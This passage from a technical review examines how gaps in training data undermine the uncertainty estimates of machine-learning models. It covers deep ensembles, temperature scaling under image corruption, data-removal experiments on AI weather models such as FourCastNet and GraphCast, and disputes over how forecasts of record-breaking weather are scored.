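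The earlier examples show where $b$ comes from. If half of all complications are missing from the records, every member learns a risk of 30% instead of 60%, and their estimates get closer together as the number of records grows. If $z$ is not among the inputs, no member can respond to it. If $z$ is always zero in the training data, training never changes a linear model's weight on $z$, so the weight keeps its random starting value. If those starting values are around 0.1 in size, the members' forecasts would differ by roughly 0.1 when $z$ becomes 1, but all of them would be wrong by about 5.

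Extrapolation can even make an ensemble's members agree more. Take two logistic models with weights of 2 and 1.5. At $x = 1$ they give 0.88 and 0.82, but at $x = 5$, where they have no data, they give 0.99995 and 0.9994. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a related result for ensembles of ReLU classifiers. As one feature moves ever further from the data, the ensemble's uncertainty settles at a fixed level instead of continuing to rise, provided that the network responds to every feature in the outermost regions. The paper concludes that such uncertainty cannot reliably identify unfamiliar inputs.

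Ensemble members also share the limitations of their design. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) notes that because all members come from the same class of models, their spread does not reflect the possibility that the whole class is wrong. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) demonstrates this on a synthetic problem with a pattern the models could not represent. Given a large training set, an ensemble became highly confident in incorrect answers.

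*Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) tests how much of the epistemic uncertainty a deep ensemble captures. The data came from a known curve that was intricate and almost noise-free on one side, and simple and noisy on the other. The ten networks in the ensemble smoothed over the intricate part. Because they agreed there, the disagreement term was low where the forecasts were systematically wrong, and the noise term included the error instead. The noise term widens the interval, so a forecaster might not be badly overconfident in that region, but would wrongly conclude that a better model could not help.

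For comparison, Jiménez and colleagues also drew 20 fresh data sets and trained ten networks on each. The forecasts varied more across these 200 networks than within the ensemble, because the ensemble's members share one data set and their spread leaves out the variation between samples. Resampling the original data, the usual substitute for fresh data, still underestimated this variation in their tests, and it cannot produce cases missing from the original data.

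*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) is more favourable to deep ensembles. In its experiments, most of the variation appeared to come from the randomness of training, which deep ensembles capture, and less from the choice of sample. Even if that holds generally, it only concerns how much forecasts vary around their average, not shared error, which is how far that average is from the truth.

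Whether ensemble members differ enough to be useful also depends on the kind of network. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that pass information along the links of a graph, such as a road map. On a data set of traffic speeds, a five-member ensemble had a typical error of 13.6, against 16.4 for a baseline that gave the same forecast everywhere. But the ensemble's logarithmic score (lower is better) was 2.39, much worse than the baseline's 1.37, because its intervals were far too narrow. A single network scored 2.51, so the ensemble hardly helped. On six further data sets, the ensembles mostly beat the baseline, but they gave the correct outcomes only slightly more probability than single networks did, and ten members did no better than five. Vieira and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing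 between neighbours in the graph, which makes independently trained members similar.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound and checking separately for systematic error with held-out data or expert knowledge. This seems right, but held-out data only help if they contain what the training data lacked. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, similarly advises testing whether ensemble members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs rather than assuming they do.

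### What theory leaves open

None of these arguments gives a failure rate. The theorem on ReLU networks does not cover how often real forecasts use inputs far enough from the training data to matter. The coefficient of 5 and the missing half of the complications are example values chosen to make the arithmetic clear. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined, but they designed their tests to expose it.

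The training data cannot determine these numbers, because as long as $z$ stays at 0, the records would be the same whether its coefficient was 5 or 0. For the same reason, nobody can estimate a model's error from new inputs alone without assuming something about how those inputs relate to outcomes. But researchers can deliberately create a gap, for instance by removing the strongest storms from a weather model's training data, and then count how often the forecasts fail.

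## Controlled experiments that remove or corrupt data

An AI model may forecast a record storm as an ordinary one because its training data lacked similar storms, but the same error can come from wrong starting conditions or from a network that blurs sharp features, as many do. Past forecasts cannot separate these explanations very well, because the rarest storms in the data are also the most violent, and violent storms are hard to forecast for other reasons. An experimenter can isolate the effect of missing data by training the same network twice, once on all the data and once without the strong storms, and testing both versions on the same storms. If a difference persists across repeated training runs with different random starting weights, the removal caused it.

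### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on FourCastNet, an AI weather model. FourCastNet uses the current state of the global atmosphere to predict its state six hours later, then applies the same step to its own output. Its training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

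Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centre, so Sun and colleagues deleted every training sample with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere within 30 degrees of the equator. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. Since a smaller training set could itself reduce skill, they also trained a version without a random quarter of the samples but with every major cyclone. Two more versions each excluded the major cyclones of one ocean basin. They trained each version five times from different random weights, for a total of 25 networks. Each network took about a week to train on four high-end processors.

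The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which the study defines as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours.

| Removed from the training data | Share of samples | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random samples without major cyclones | 25% | About the same |
| All major cyclones | 25% | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
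| Major cyclones in the Western Pacific | about 13% | In that basin, weaker than with all the data, but often below 970 hPa |
| Major cyclones in the North Atlantic | about 2% | In that basin, weaker than with all the data, but often below 970 hPa |

Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours in 2023, shows the failure most clearly. For each version of the training data, the five networks each made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting states. With all the data, or with a random quarter missing, almost all of the 255 forecasts showed the pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Without major cyclones in training, every forecast showed Lee weakening from the start and then slowly strengthening again. In an article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that the pressure in these forecasts never dropped below 980 hPa, while Lee reached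 960 hPa in ERA5.

The other storms gave similar results. When the forecasts began a day before a storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the networks trained without major cyclones strengthened it at first, but the strengthening slowed sharply as the real storm approached that limit. When the forecasts began a day after, from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, the networks weakened it. They pulled an unfamiliar state back towards the familiar range, whereas a logistic model fails by extending a straight line too far. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to blow up.

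All 255 forecasts for Lee, which came from five separately trained networks, were wrong in the same direction, as one would expect when ensemble members share an error. But their spread is not a fair measure of stated confidence, because Sun and colleagues shrank the differences between starting states to a tenth of the size that the European weather centre estimates. They also measured errors in pressure rather than how often an interval contained the true value. Larger starting differences would have widened the spread, but probably not enough to include the actual outcome, since the networks weakened even storms that were already strong at the start.

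The usual checks would not have revealed the problem, which appeared only in a test on the kind of storm left out of training. The version trained without major cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather, the tracks of Category 5 storms and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

A check against physics would not have helped much either. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds circling a cyclone approximately satisfy

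$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{V^2}{r} + fV,$$

where $V$ is the wind speed around the centre, $r$ the distance from it, $Z$ the height of a surface of equal pressure, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a term for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obey this balance. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke it, and the version trained on all the data was no more consistent than the version without major cyclones. An alarm based on this balance would have gone off for good and bad forecasts alike.

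Removing major cyclones from only one basin hurt the forecasts far less. Both versions trained this way forecast intensification for all the test storms in the basin whose major cyclones had been removed. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the version trained without that basin's major cyclones did about as well as the one trained on all the data. Sun and colleagues claim only "some skill" here, which seems right, since the forecasts for most storms were still worse than with all the data. They suggest this is because the networks had fewer intense cyclones to learn from. The Atlantic result is the weaker test, because strong Atlantic cyclones make up so few of the samples.

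### Why strong storms outside the tropics did not help

The training data for the version without major cyclones still included many very low pressures, because the deletion applied only to the tropics. Pressure in mid-latitude winter storms often falls below 988 hPa, and the global data included pressures as low as those in a Category 5 cyclone.

But the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from rising moist air, which releases heat as its vapour condenses, and its strongest winds circle close to the centre. A midlatitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air masses. As a result, wind speed in the tropics rises as pressure drops below 1,000 hPa, while low pressure in the middle latitudes quite often comes with light winds. The network computes each forecast from 20 variables across the globe, so what it learns about low pressure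 in one kind of storm may not apply to the other.

This makes gaps harder to find. A monitor that compared each input with its global range in the training data would have classified Hurricane Lee's pressure as normal. To detect the gap, it would have to check combinations of variables, such as low pressure with high wind in the tropics, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of variables.

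### Dubai's rainfall in 2024

The one-basin result suggested that a model could forecast a storm unlike anything in a region's history if it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A real case came in April 2024, when Dubai had a storm with no local precedent. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that ERA5 rainfall, averaged over a 100 by 100 km box around the city, peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The highest value there between 1979 and 2021 was 33 mm. Rain gauges recorded much more than this average, with 144 mm at Dubai's airport and 259.5 mm in 24 hours at the country's wettest station, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier. The AI models learned from ERA5, so Sun and colleagues also scored them against it.

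Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. GraphCast had already forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing and location right but forecast only about 25 mm five days ahead.

GraphCast and AIFS could have got this right in either of two ways, which Sun and colleagues call "extrapolation" and "translocation". A model extrapolates when it learns from weaker storms near Dubai and extends the pattern to stronger ones, and translocates when it learns from storms of equal or greater strength in other regions. Translocation was at least possible, because the training data contained many similar storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with at least as much rain as Dubai's.

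Retraining GraphCast from scratch without those storms would have required too much computation, so Sun and colleagues instead trained the finished model further on altered data from 2008 to 2017. In these data, no similar storm outside the Dubai area produced more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. They left the data for the Dubai area unchanged. The altered model's forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly and its global accuracy hardly changed.

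Sun and colleagues take this as causal evidence for translocation. It is good evidence that rainfall in distant storms affects the forecast for Dubai, but it is weaker evidence against extrapolation than the cyclone experiment. Capping the rain replaces strong examples with false ones, which teach the model that rainfall in storms of this kind never exceeds 30 mm. A model that could extrapolate would probably learn that limit too. The experiment also uses the original GraphCast for comparison. A copy given the same extra training on uncapped data would have been a better control.

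Missing data were only one cause of the weak forecasts in this study. The training data included midlatitude storms with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. Yet GraphCast's five-day forecasts for the five wettest such storms of 2020 to 2023, which each brought roughly 90 to 100 mm, peaked between 30 and 60 mm. The rarity of such storms may explain part of the shortfall, and blurring may explain another part. Networks learn large-scale patterns more readily than small ones. Training also favors smooth forecasts, because a sharp peak placed slightly wrong is penalized twice, for the rain it missed and for the rain that did not fall. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai suggest blurring. Its one-day forecast reached 44 mm, well above the local record, so a lack of local examples can't be the only reason its five-day forecast was low.

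This affects what should count as incomplete data. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that an event without precedent at one location may have precedents elsewhere in a global training set. A model's success or failure on real record-breaking weather is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether its training data included similar events anywhere.

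### How general is the failure to extrapolate?

The cyclone experiment covers one fairly old model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the limitation because they learn in a similar way, but call this speculation. Newer models forecast cyclones better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 cyclones and found that the operational ones had a larger advantage over the European centre's physics-based ensemble near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether newer models share the limitation, because these models had strong cyclones in their training data.

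*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a removal experiment with a more favourable result. The experiment tested StormGen, a network that generates possible rainfall sequences. Its developers excluded from training 96 periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still generated storms well beyond the range of its training data, so FourCastNet's failure does not hold for all neural networks. StormGen's task was easier in one respect, because the developers told the network that each withheld storm belonged to an extreme category, though not how long or intense it was, whereas a forecasting model has to work out for itself that an extreme is coming.

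Experiments can also add missing data. *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* reports that retraining AI models on just a few very rare extremes, simulated with a physics-based model, was enough for them to forecast such events accurately. If adding the missing cases fixes the forecasts, their absence was probably the main problem. This remedy requires knowing which cases are missing and having a physical model good enough to simulate them. Weather forecasters have such models, but people forecasting retail demand or elections usually do not.

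### Corrupting the inputs

The removal experiments measure forecast error but provide little information about calibration. Much of the controlled work on calibration instead leaves the training data intact and corrupts the test inputs, which are mostly images. Calibration is easy to measure at every level of corruption because a classifier gives a probability for each class and the researcher already knows the correct class.

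Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, credit Ovadia and colleagues with showing in 2019 that temperature scaling works on data like the training data but frequently fails under even a moderate shift. Lehmann's team repeated the test on current models for satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, as a developer with no damaged images would.

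The classifiers' average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% at the third level of cloud, and 15% at the fifth. Their confidence fell much less. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after temperature scaling.

| Images used to train the encoder | Clean images | Third level of cloud | Third level, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
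| General photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

A small example shows why the correction did nothing. Suppose a yes-or-no model always outputs a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time on clear images. The best temperature for those images is then 1, which changes nothing. If the model is right only 60% of the time under cloud, it is overconfident by 0.3 there, which can't be detected from the clear images. A temperature of 5.4 would lower the confidence to 0.6 and fix the forecasts under cloud, but no single temperature is right for both conditions, because this one would make the model underconfident by 0.3 on clear images.

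Other methods tend to have a similar trade-off. Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the simple classifier with a Gaussian process, which keeps a distribution of possible functions instead of one best fit. Under severe cloud, the Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence with about the same accuracy. On clean images, though, its ECE was 0.108, three times that of the simple classifier. It was also harder to train, and the first configuration they tried gave unstable results for several encoders.

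Ensembles did only a little better than temperature scaling. For one encoder, Prithvi, averaging five classifiers lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. All five classifiers used the same encoder's output, so none of them could use information that the encoder lost under cloud. Training five whole networks would have been a stronger test of ensembles.

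Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, had better results with ensembles. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks and tested them under real shifts, such as a change in hospital scanner, tissue stain or wildlife camera region, instead of artificial damage. Ensembles of three classifiers, drawn from networks of different designs, were better calibrated than single classifiers on both familiar and shifted data. Classifiers built on large pretrained models were also better calibrated than those trained from scratch.

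In that study, Roschewitz and colleagues corrected single classifiers most effectively by adding photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the held-out images used for recalibration. They added about one texture for every ten images. This improved calibration under shift on every task, even for mammograms and tissue slides. The textures probably raise the fitted temperature, which lowers the classifier's confidence on all images. This would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. For ensembles, the textures often made calibration under shift worse. With or without textures, a calibration method designed for shifted data did no better than plain temperature scaling.

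The trade-off may be avoidable. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that removes fine detail from some training images, so that the network relies less on textures that vary between cameras or hospitals. The method also adjusts any training step that would worsen calibration on the original images. On tissue slides, it reduced a version of the calibration error under shift by 40% without reducing performance on familiar data. It helps when the shift mainly affects fine detail, which a developer has to guess in advance.

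Lehmann and colleagues also found that the 16 encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost no help in predicting their ranking under cloud. The rank correlation at the third level was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, although 16 encoders are too few to estimate it precisely. Low confidence did not reliably identify the classifiers' mistakes. Discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the damage increased.

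One possible explanation is that the encoders trained on satellite images detect too little of the corruption. Their internal representation of an image changed less under corruption than that of encoders trained on photographs, and they made more than twice as many confident errors on the images whose representation had changed the most. The evidence is a correlation across 15 encoders with at least one clear exception, Panopticon, whose representations were also stable but which was the least overconfident of all.

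Lehmann and colleagues also varied the amount of training data and found that calibration was worst when they kept only 1% of it. FourCastNet did not get noticeably worse when trained without a random quarter of its data. These results are compatible, since removing a random quarter still leaves examples of almost everything, while keeping a random 1% of a few thousand images leaves only a handful per class.

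### From images to forecasts

Temperature scaling should also fail in forecasting, because the argument does not depend on images. The size of the failure may differ, since the ECE of 0.40 reflects these encoders, simple classifiers and artificial clouds. Roschewitz and colleagues caution that results on artificial damage do not always hold for real shifts.

The image experiments also test only some of the ways data can be incomplete. They degrade the input but leave the right answer unchanged, as when cloud obscures a forest in a photograph. This makes them a reasonable stand-in for a forecast with a failed sensor, but a poor one for a concept shift such as a lockdown. In the cyclone experiment, by contrast, the inputs were as accurate as ever, but the network lacked examples of what such states lead to, so a detector of damaged inputs would not have flagged Hurricane Lee.

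Direct tests of forecasting models with altered inputs are scarcer. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) notes that little published work examines how imperfect inputs affect AI forecasts of hurricane tracks. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) altered the starting conditions of a 2017 storm in California to represent a future climate, and compared AI forecasts with those of a physics-based model. Two of the AI models, one of them built on the same type of network as FourCastNet, lost almost all of the added climate signal within 24 hours. Like the cyclone networks, they drifted back towards the weather in their training data.

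## Hindcasts of weather beyond the historical record

Removing data from a training set shows that a gap can ruin a forecast, but not how often the models forecasters use encounter such gaps. Researchers study this with hindcasts, in which they run each model on a past year using only data available before each forecast, then score the results on weather that broke local records. Hindcast studies in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about AI models, and they disagree mostly about how to score the forecasts.

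### Records broken in 2018 and 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the single high-resolution run of the European weather centre's physics-based model. It defines a record as the most extreme value in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month. Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on exactly those years.

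Checking 244,450 land cells twice a day yields 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. These records are not independent, because a heatwave like the one in Siberia in early 2020 breaks records in many neighbouring cells at once.

Over the whole of 2020, all three AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly every lead time, and GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was largest in the first few days. The 2018 forecasts, available only for GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, showed the same pattern.

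The AI models' forecasts were also generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and the errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The models forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. Zhang and colleagues compare this pattern to a soft cap near the most extreme value in each place's training data, and conclude that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expect AI models that produce ensembles to have the same problem, because those models learn from the same data.

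In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke says that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

If this is right, the failure that researchers produced in FourCastNet by deleting strong cyclones from its training data also occurs in other models whenever the weather is unprecedented. Two replies from October 2026 accept that the raw AI forecasts were too low on record days but dispute that a failure to extrapolate is the reason.

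### The forecaster's dilemma

The first objection is that Zhang and colleagues chose which days to score based on the observed outcomes. Suppose that, given everything a forecaster could know, the temperature on a set of days follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38, and its errors average zero over all these days.

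Now keep only the days that turned out hotter than some threshold $u$. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average outcome on those days is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Y > u] = \mu + \sigma\,\frac{\varphi(a)}{1 - \Phi(a)}, \qquad a = \frac{u - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the area under it to the left of $a$. Days above 40 average 41.05 degrees, so the perfect forecast of 38 now looks 3.05 degrees too low. On days above 42 it looks 4.75 degrees too low, and on days above 44, 6.57 degrees. The apparent bias grows almost in a straight line, although the forecast never changed and nothing capped it.

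*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any distribution. Raising the threshold removes the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so the average of the rest cannot fall, while the forecast stays the same. Errors that grow with the margin of a record therefore don't by themselves show that a model can't extrapolate.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes the bad incentive this kind of scoring creates. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy." The problem also occurs outside weather forecasting. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which somebody asks whether the demand forecast had predicted it. Even a calibrated forecast will usually look too low on such a day.

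How much of the measured error this explains is another matter. The example holds the forecast at 38, but real forecasts rise before hot days. Suppose the forecast mean itself varies from day to day around a seasonal normal $m$, with standard deviation $\tau$, and outcomes scatter around it with standard deviation $\sigma$. If both follow bell curves, a perfect forecast falls short of an outcome $y$ by an average of

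$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}\,(y - m).$$

With $\tau = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, plausible values for a good short-range forecast, the shortfall is only 0.1 degrees for each degree above normal. Selection can produce a steep line only when forecasts are poor. So the objection shows that the pattern could arise without a cap, but it doesn't establish that it did.

Zhang and colleagues had also anticipated this dilemma. In a separate check, they kept only cases in which HRES and an operational version of GraphCast both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had the smaller errors. Selecting cases by forecast avoids the dilemma, but the sample is much smaller and leaves out every record GraphCast failed to forecast. They also counted false alarms alongside missed records, and HRES had the better trade-off between the two.

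### Averages and single runs

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) raise a second objection in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. They argue that comparing the three AI models with HRES confuses the type of a forecast with its quality. The AI models were trained to minimise squared error or a similar penalty, so their forecasts are averages, which seldom reach a record, whereas HRES computes one possible course of the weather.

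The 38-degree example shows how far this argument applies. The table compares the perfect average with a perfect single run, which is one random draw from the true bell curve.

| | Average (always 38) | One random run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts above 40 | 0% | 16% |
| Mean error on days above 40 | −3.05 | −3.05 |
| Typical error on days above 40 | 3.18 | 3.76 |
| Typical error on all days | 2.00 | 2.83 |

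("Typical error" is the root mean square error, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used.)

The first row supports the objection. The weather and the single run each exceed 40 degrees on 16% of these days, but the average never does. So even a perfect AI model that forecasts averages should forecast too few records.

The other rows do not. On the hot days, the single run has the same mean error as the average and a larger typical error, because chance variation in the run is unrelated to chance variation in the weather. A difference in forecast type should have put HRES behind on records, but it was ahead. The difference also does not explain why HRES's lead was largest at short range, where the possible outcomes are close together and an average is nearly the same as a single run.

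Wessel and colleagues report that on record-breaking days in 2022, HRES was warmer than the mean of the centre's ensemble more than 80% of the time. They attribute this to HRES being a single run, which does not shrink towards the average. But a run that differed from the other members only by chance would be warmer than their mean about half the time, so HRES must have differed in some other way. One possible explanation is its finer grid, which had a spacing of about 9 km in 2022, compared with about 18 km for the ensemble.

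There is also reason to doubt that missing data caused the AI models' shortfall. The operational GraphCast in Zhang and colleagues' study had received extra training on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the record-breaking weather of 2020 used in the test. It still did worse than HRES on those events.

### Which data count as the truth

A better explanation for the temperature results may be that Zhang and colleagues used different data to measure the errors of the AI models and HRES. No instrument records the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. This is common practice and avoids penalizing a model for differences between the two data sets.

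Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored forecasts from 2020, using the same target for every model. The table shows typical errors two days ahead for the heat records (in degrees) and wind records (in metres per second) in ERA5.

| Records | Measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat | HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
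| Wind | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For both heat and cold records, the ranking of HRES and the AI models reverses when the same forecasts of the same events are scored against ERA5 instead of the HRES analysis. For heat, most of the change comes from HRES, whose error is more than twice as large against ERA5 as against its own analysis, while the AI models' errors hardly change. The two data sets also differ on when records were broken. ERA5 has 7,754 heat records in this sample and the HRES analysis has 4,102, but only 2,548 are in both.

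This also weakens Zhang and colleagues' check on selection, which used the HRES analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only cases in which GraphCast and HRES both forecast a heat record. In those cases, HRES had a smaller error than GraphCast when measured against the HRES analysis (0.90 degrees versus 1.09), but a larger error when measured against ERA5 (1.31 versus 1.07). Van Velthoven and colleagues used a coarser grid, different dates and the ordinary version of GraphCast, so their test doesn't exactly repeat Zhang and colleagues' check.

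The wind result is firmer, because HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records regardless of which data set was used to select the events and which was used to measure the errors. Averaging probably contributes to this, because it flattens sharp peaks, which are more common in wind than in temperature. But the result still depends on the selection rule. On wind records that both HRES and the AI model being compared with it had forecast, each of the three AI models had a smaller error than HRES when measured against ERA5.

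### Scores for extremes that keep every day

Evaluators can avoid the forecaster's dilemma by scoring every day with a score that emphasizes extremes. The simplest version applies the Brier score to the event "the temperature passes the record". On days when the true chance of this is 0.16, suppose an honest forecaster says 0.16 and an alarmist says 0.6. If only the record-breaking days are scored, the honest forecaster's average penalty is 0.71 and the alarmist's is 0.16. Over all of these days, the honest forecaster's average penalty is 0.13 and the alarmist's is 0.33.

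That score ignores how far the temperature goes past the record. The threshold-weighted CRPS covers this by taking the CRPS integral only above a threshold $t$:

$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{t}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx.$$

If $t$ is 40 degrees, a forecast gets the same score whether the day reaches 30 or 39, and that score penalizes any probability the forecast placed above 40. If the day reaches 43, the penalty depends on how much probability the forecast gave to temperatures that high. The score stays proper as long as the evaluator sets the threshold from past data, without looking at the outcome.

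Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, converted each model's single-number forecasts into probability distributions before applying the weighted score. They used a relative of isotonic regression fitted to the outcomes. If the temperature usually reaches 38 degrees when a model forecasts 36, the conversion corrects for it. After the conversion, GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, ahead of HRES, and the ranking changed little at record-breaking thresholds.

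The AI forecasts that looked too low still contained a lot of information about extremes, but that doesn't help a user who reads the raw number as a forecast of the peak. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that the conversion also uses the same outcomes that determine the score, so a forecaster correcting future forecasts might gain less from it.

### Heat records in 2022

Ensembles are a better test for confident errors because they avoid comparing averages with single runs and also estimate the forecast's uncertainty. Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (the operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast), with the European centre's physics-based ensemble. They scored forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, from 12 hours to five days ahead, mainly against the HRES analysis.

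Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of that year's heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The physics-based ensemble's short-range forecasts were all below London's record of July 19, 2022.

These shares come only from days that broke a record, so they have the same selection problem as before, and a high miss rate doesn't by itself show that an ensemble is overconfident. In the 38-degree example, all 50 members of a perfect ensemble would fall below the outcome on 2% of all days, but on 12% of days above 40 degrees and 60% of days above 42.

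However, scores that include every day show the same pattern. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 24% over the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherGen improved it by 21%. The physics-based ensemble also appears to have been the overconfident one, since records happened 1.48 times as often as its probabilities implied. That ratio was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and only slightly lower for WeatherGen.

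Wessel and colleagues fixed part of this ensemble's problem with a standard statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from 2018 and 2019, that adjusts its mean and spread in each grid cell. The correction reduced the share of records that exceeded every member to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. But the corrected forecasts gave records too much probability, with a ratio of 0.72, and their Brier score improved by only 14%. A low miss rate can therefore result from forecasts that are too wide.

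The results also depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at three days ahead. At three and a half days, when it is daytime over most of the land, the AI ensembles were better again. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check because neither AI model had trained on them directly. Against these measurements, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half.

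The AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble at the stations, but half of the station records (50–52%) were still hotter than any of their members predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because a thermometer measures one spot and the forecast describes a cell tens of kilometres wide.

### Further beyond the record

A weakness of this test is that WeatherNext 2 had trained on data up to 2021, while the records only ran to 2017. Some of the "records" of 2022 may therefore have been within its training range. Van Velthoven and colleagues used records up to 2021 and also asked whether the AI models' advantage lasts as the weather moves further past them. They measured the margin in units of local variability,

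$$d = \frac{x - r}{s},$$

where $x$ is the new value, $r$ the old record and $s$ the standard deviation of that month's yearly extremes at that place. For cold, the sign flips. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three smaller AI ensembles, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, on forecasts two to ten days ahead.

In two-day forecasts measured against ERA5, all four AI models improved on the physics-based ensemble's weighted score, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. At ten days, the gains shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For heat, the two-day advantage grew to 55–62% when the threshold was raised to two standard deviations beyond the record. If the AI models had a hard limit near the local record, that advantage should have disappeared as the threshold rose.

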